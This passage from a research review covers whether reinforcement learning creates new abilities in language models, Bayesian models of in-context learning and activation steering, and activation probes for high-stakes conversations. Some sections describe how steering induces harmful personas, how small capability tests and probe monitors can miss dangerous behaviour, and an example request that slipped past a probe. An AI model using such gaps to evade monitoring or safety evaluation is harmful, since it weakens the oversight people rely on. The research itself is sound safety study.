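Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had a single attempt, but the original models did better when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 grade-school problems it solved most rarely, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrowed the range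 of problems it could solve. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one did extend that range.

Tanaka co-supervised a study that reached a similar result and investigated why. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) separated planning a solution from carrying it out. On high-school mathematics, even a model with half a billion weights usually chose a valid plan but often made mistakes carrying it out. In one problem, a larger model from the same family had a chance of success that depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block". Reinforcement learning mainly made execution steadier. It did not enable the models to solve test problems they couldn't solve before, a limit the researchers call a "coverage wall".

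The researchers then built an artificial task to find out when a model can get past the limit on the problems it can solve. Reinforcement learning extended the range of solvable problems more when they removed misleading hints from the data, reduced the number of possible actions, or supplied four times as many training problems. So the limit depends at least partly on the data.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones. They taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of text, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer ones, and the skill carried over to a different task whose individual steps the model already knew. Ordinary training on the same data did not have these effects. Yuan and colleagues also object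 to evidence from repeated attempts, because in their experiments the gap between the original and trained models closed only on tasks where the original already did well.

Whether fine-tuning creates new abilities depends partly on what counts as new. By the standard that Okawa and colleagues used for images, an unseen combination of known skills counts. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, applied a stricter standard and looked for new methods of reasoning. They trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the model trained on both methods used the right one for each puzzle and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60%, and none of them developed the other method.

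*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Qu trained three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models, while the third went from 0% to 48% on the first attempt. The third model improved because, according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning began, so there was occasionally a correct answer to reward. A hundred worked examples of combined problems were enough for reinforcement learning to start working on the other two as well.

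So "add or select" is a poor way to frame the question. Reinforcement learning can turn a very rare combination into a reliable skill, but it needs some successes to begin with. This complicates safety testing, because a tester who makes a few dozen attempts could miss a combination that later training would make routine. Testing skills separately can also mislead. Some of Qu's models almost always failed to add three to the first digit when that was the whole task, but did it correctly within longer problems.

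All this evidence comes from fairly small models, and much of it from artificial tasks. Qin and colleagues say their results can't rule out new behaviour in larger models with more training.

### Leaving things out of pretraining

If fine-tuning leaves unwanted abilities in place, developers could try to keep models from learning them by filtering the pretraining data. The model whose pretraining data had no plot twists is a small test of this idea. It took about 300 steps to write twists as often as one of the fine-tuned models did after 30, so leaving twists out of pretraining made learning them roughly ten times slower but did not prevent it.

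Twists may be a hard case for filtering, since a model trained on thousands of other stories has already learned most of what it needs to write one. A model can't easily infer a specific technical fact from unrelated text, so filtering might last longer against that kind of knowledge than against a style or a general skill.

Filtering the training data also has practical drawbacks. Developers must decide what to remove before the most expensive part of training, and they will miss some of it. What remains may do no harm if it falls below a threshold like those Okawa and colleagues found. But if later training can combine skills that are harmless separately, a model might still gain a dangerous ability even if developers removed every description of it.

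## How prompts and internal changes shift a language model's beliefs

People can change how a language model behaves without changing its weights, which are set during training. One way is **in-context learning**, in which examples in the prompt change the behaviour. Another is **activation steering**, in which a researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. Members of the group and their partners describe both as changes in what the model believes. They define a model's **belief** in a concept as the probability the model appears, from its behaviour, to assign to that concept, which implies nothing about consciousness.

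### Odds and evidence

Suppose a bag holds five coins, one of which has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it. Before the first toss, the probability that it is the two-headed coin, called the **prior**, is 1/5. The **odds** are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they are 1 to 4.

A two-headed coin always lands heads, and an ordinary coin does so half the time. Each head is therefore twice as likely if the coin is two-headed, and by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds:

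odds after the evidence = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

After two heads the odds are even, and after three they are 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The **log odds** start at −1.39, and each head adds 0.69. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. To turn any other log odds *z* into a probability, one uses the logistic function:

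p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Log odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. So if evidence adds to the log odds at a steady rate, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. It barely moves at first, climbs quickly around 50% and then levels off.

### When models memorize and when they generalize

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to explain why a model learns one way of using its prompt and not another. They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of synthetic task. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. A training sequence lists balls drawn from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and the model has to predict the next ball.

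There are two good strategies for this:

- The **memorizing predictor** compares the draws with every urn in the training data, works out which urns they probably came from, and averages the mixes of those urns.
- The **generalizing predictor** ignores the training urns. It counts the balls of each colour in the sequence, adds one to each count, and predicts from the resulting proportions. This works for new urns too.

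The researchers varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 4,096 and trained most of the models for 100,000 steps. Models trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalized first and memorized later, so longer training made them worse at new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating the training data as evidence about which strategy to use:

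log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data. ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is, with each predictor's complexity raised to the power β.

To estimate complexity, they compressed each predictor's code and data with several programs and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so its file grows with the number of urns, while the generalizing predictor's file stays the same size. Early in training, this difference in complexity outweighs the memorizing predictor's better fit to the training data, so the model generalizes. The advantage in fit adds up as training continues, and the model switches to memorizing once it outweighs the complexity, which takes longer when there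 are more urns.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ for each version of a task, then predicted a model's outputs as a blend of the two strategies. On their measures of fit, where 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.97 for the urns, 0.97 for a task of fitting straight-line relationships and 0.92 for a classification task. The formula also implies that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of urns. The measured times followed this pattern, although the last two switches measured came later than predicted.

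These are strong results for a formula with three fitted numbers, but the researchers chose settings in which two known strategies explain nearly everything the model does. The formula also doesn't apply at the very start of training, and the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn. Nobody could list all the strategies of a large language model.

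### Adding up prompts and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ready-made language models by following one concept at a time. In one task, models labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels switched, so that good news might count as "negative". The concept is the switched labelling, and the alternative is the ordinary one.

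A model starts with a strong prior for the ordinary labelling, so its initial log odds for the new labelling, *b*, are negative. Each example in the prompt that uses the new labels is evidence for the new labelling and raises the log odds. Language models gain less from each further example, whereas an ideal learner would gain the same amount from every one. If the *n*th example adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α between 0 and 1, then *N* examples together add about γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant.

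To steer the model, the researchers recorded its activations at one layer for examples with the new labels and for examples with the ordinary ones. They averaged each set and subtracted the ordinary-label average from the new-label average to get a direction *d*. They then added *m* times this direction to the model's activations *v*, giving *v* + *m*·*d*.

The effect on the log odds follows from an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. In the form they use, the log odds of a concept are a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations, *w*·*v*. Steering changes that sum to *w*·*v* + *m*(*w*·*d*). The added part is *m* times a fixed number, *a*, whatever the prompt contains. This is why they describe steering as a shift in the prior. Putting the three parts together gives:

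log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- *m* is the strength of the steering, and is negative when the researchers steer away from the concept.
- *a* is the change in log odds for each unit of steering.
- *b* is the log odds with no steering and no examples.
- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- γ sets how much the examples count.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose value.

The researchers choose *m* and *N*, and fit the other four numbers to the model's behaviour. The logistic function then turns the log odds into a probability. The new labelling becomes more likely than the old one when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

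N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If *a*·*m* + *b* is already positive, the model favours the concept without any examples.

In an invented model with *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering is at 4² = 16 examples. Steering with *m* = 2 lowers it to 2² = 4, and *m* = −2 raises it to 6² = 36. The table shows this model's probability of using the new labels.

| Examples | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
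|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Bigelow and colleagues emphasize how suddenly behaviour can change near the crossover, though how sudden the change is depends on the parameter values. The unsteered model in the table rises fairly gradually, from 12% to 88% between 4 and 36 examples. With *b* = −12 and γ = 3, the crossover is still at 16 examples, but the same rise happens between about 11 and 22. Sudden shifts matter for safety because a model that behaves well in testing could behave very differently after slightly more context or steering.

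### How well the formula predicts

The main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Models rarely show these with ordinary prompts but can adopt them. Each persona had a dataset of 1,000 statements, and the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each one. The prompt contained up to 128 questions with in-character answers, followed by a new question. The in-character answer was "yes" for half the statements, so a model couldn't do well by always answering yes.

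For each persona, the researchers tested combinations of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts, averaging the model's answers over 100 random prompts for each. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.98, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave similar results, though the crossover correlation for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.91. In the sentiment task, the correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. The formula did less well on traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

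The figure of 0.98 slightly overstates how good the predictions are, because many of the results lie on the flat parts of the curve, where prediction is easy, and most of the steering strengths left out of the fitting fell between strengths the researchers had used. The 0.97 is more impressive because predicting the crossover is harder.

The formula is also limited to two-way choices. It treats even the sentiment task, which has three labels, as a choice between an old labelling and a new one. The researchers used only one method to find the steering direction and mostly tested small models, though they tried one with 70 billion weights. That model adopted the personas after only a few examples and also gave a correlation of 0.98.

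Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages, so it describes typical behaviour over many prompts and may be wrong about a particular conversation. It also fails when steering is too strong. At large values of *m*, the models' answers drifted towards chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, another small model. The researchers suggest that this model may represent beliefs nonlinearly, that their method may have found a poor direction, or that the model may lack the concept.

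### Does "belief" explain the behaviour?

A sceptic could accept these correlations and still object to the word "belief". Statisticians often add up several influences and pass the total through a logistic function, and they can use this method to model events that involve no beliefs, such as crop failures. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a language model carries out the updating.

The Bayesian account makes some testable claims, including that steering shifts the model's prior rather than acting like extra examples. In the invented model, the crossover comes at 16 examples without steering, and steering with *m* = 2 has the same initial effect as four examples. If steering shifts the prior, the steered model needs only 4 examples to reach the crossover, because the early examples keep their full effect. It would need 12 if steering acted like extra examples. The good fit supports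 a shift in the prior, but many other mechanisms could produce a curve of the same shape.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish two properties that a real belief should have. Its content is what it predicts now, and its weight is how much new evidence it takes to change it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 may both put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, an ideal observer with no initial preference would move to 60% in the first case but only to about 51% in the second.

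The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses. The prompt either listed every toss or gave only the totals. Both versions contain the same evidence about the coin, so an ideal observer would treat each as 64 tosses' worth of evidence. The models treated the list as 20 to 53 tosses' worth and the totals as 9 to 151, and larger models were no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and then treated both versions as 58 to 67 tosses' worth.

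Li and colleagues also tested steering. They added a direction to the model's activations once, at the end of a list of tosses, so that the model answered as if it had seen a different list. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new tosses removed most of the effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. A newer model with 27 billion weights kept the steered answer about as well as it kept an answer based on real tosses.

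These results are compatible with the formula, because Bigelow and colleagues kept the steering on throughout, and Li and colleagues agree that this kind of steering shifts the log odds by a constant amount. But the results are evidence against the idea that the formula describes a stored belief that the model updates as evidence arrives. Li and colleagues propose that models don't keep a running total of the evidence and instead work out each answer from the text again. They tested only beliefs about coins, and their evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from behaviour. For now, the term "belief" summarises well how a model's answers change under certain conditions, but it doesn't reliably indicate how firmly the model will hold those answers.

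### Emotions, high-stakes conversations and debates

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, used output probabilities to study how models organize a family of concepts. They took 5,000 AI-written descriptions of situations, added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probabilities a model gave to 135 emotion words. If "joy" was likely whenever "optimism" was, but "optimism" was less consistently likely when "joy" was, they placed optimism under joy in a tree.

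GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, produced no meaningful tree. In Llama 3.1, the trees grew more complex as the model size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion weights, and their groupings resembled a grouping that psychologists had made from human judgements.

The researchers then asked the largest model to name the emotion in a scene from different people's points of view. It was less accurate when it answered as a woman, a Black person, or someone with a low income or little education. When it answered as a physically disabled person, it labelled 26.5% of the emotions as frustration. Some of its mistakes resembled those of 60 human volunteers. For instance, both the female volunteers and the model's female personas tended to mistake anger for fear.

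The human comparison is fairly weak, since the volunteers had to choose one of six emotions and only 16 volunteers were Black. The "correct" answer was the emotion that another AI model's output was meant to depict. A tree of word probabilities shows how a model uses emotion words, but it doesn't show that the model understands how a user feels.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag high-stakes conversations, using AI-written examples of conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences and others where it could not. Lubana was the co-author from NTT Research, and the lead authors worked at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme. The probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model already computes.

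On conversations unlike the training examples, the probes ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The word "emergency" in a harmless question about collecting a food delivery could set off a probe, while a request that advocated "responsible money laundering" could go undetected. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

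In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) found that small initial biases among debating language models can grow into a shared bias when the models' answers contain little randomness. Mixing different kinds of agents made this less likely.
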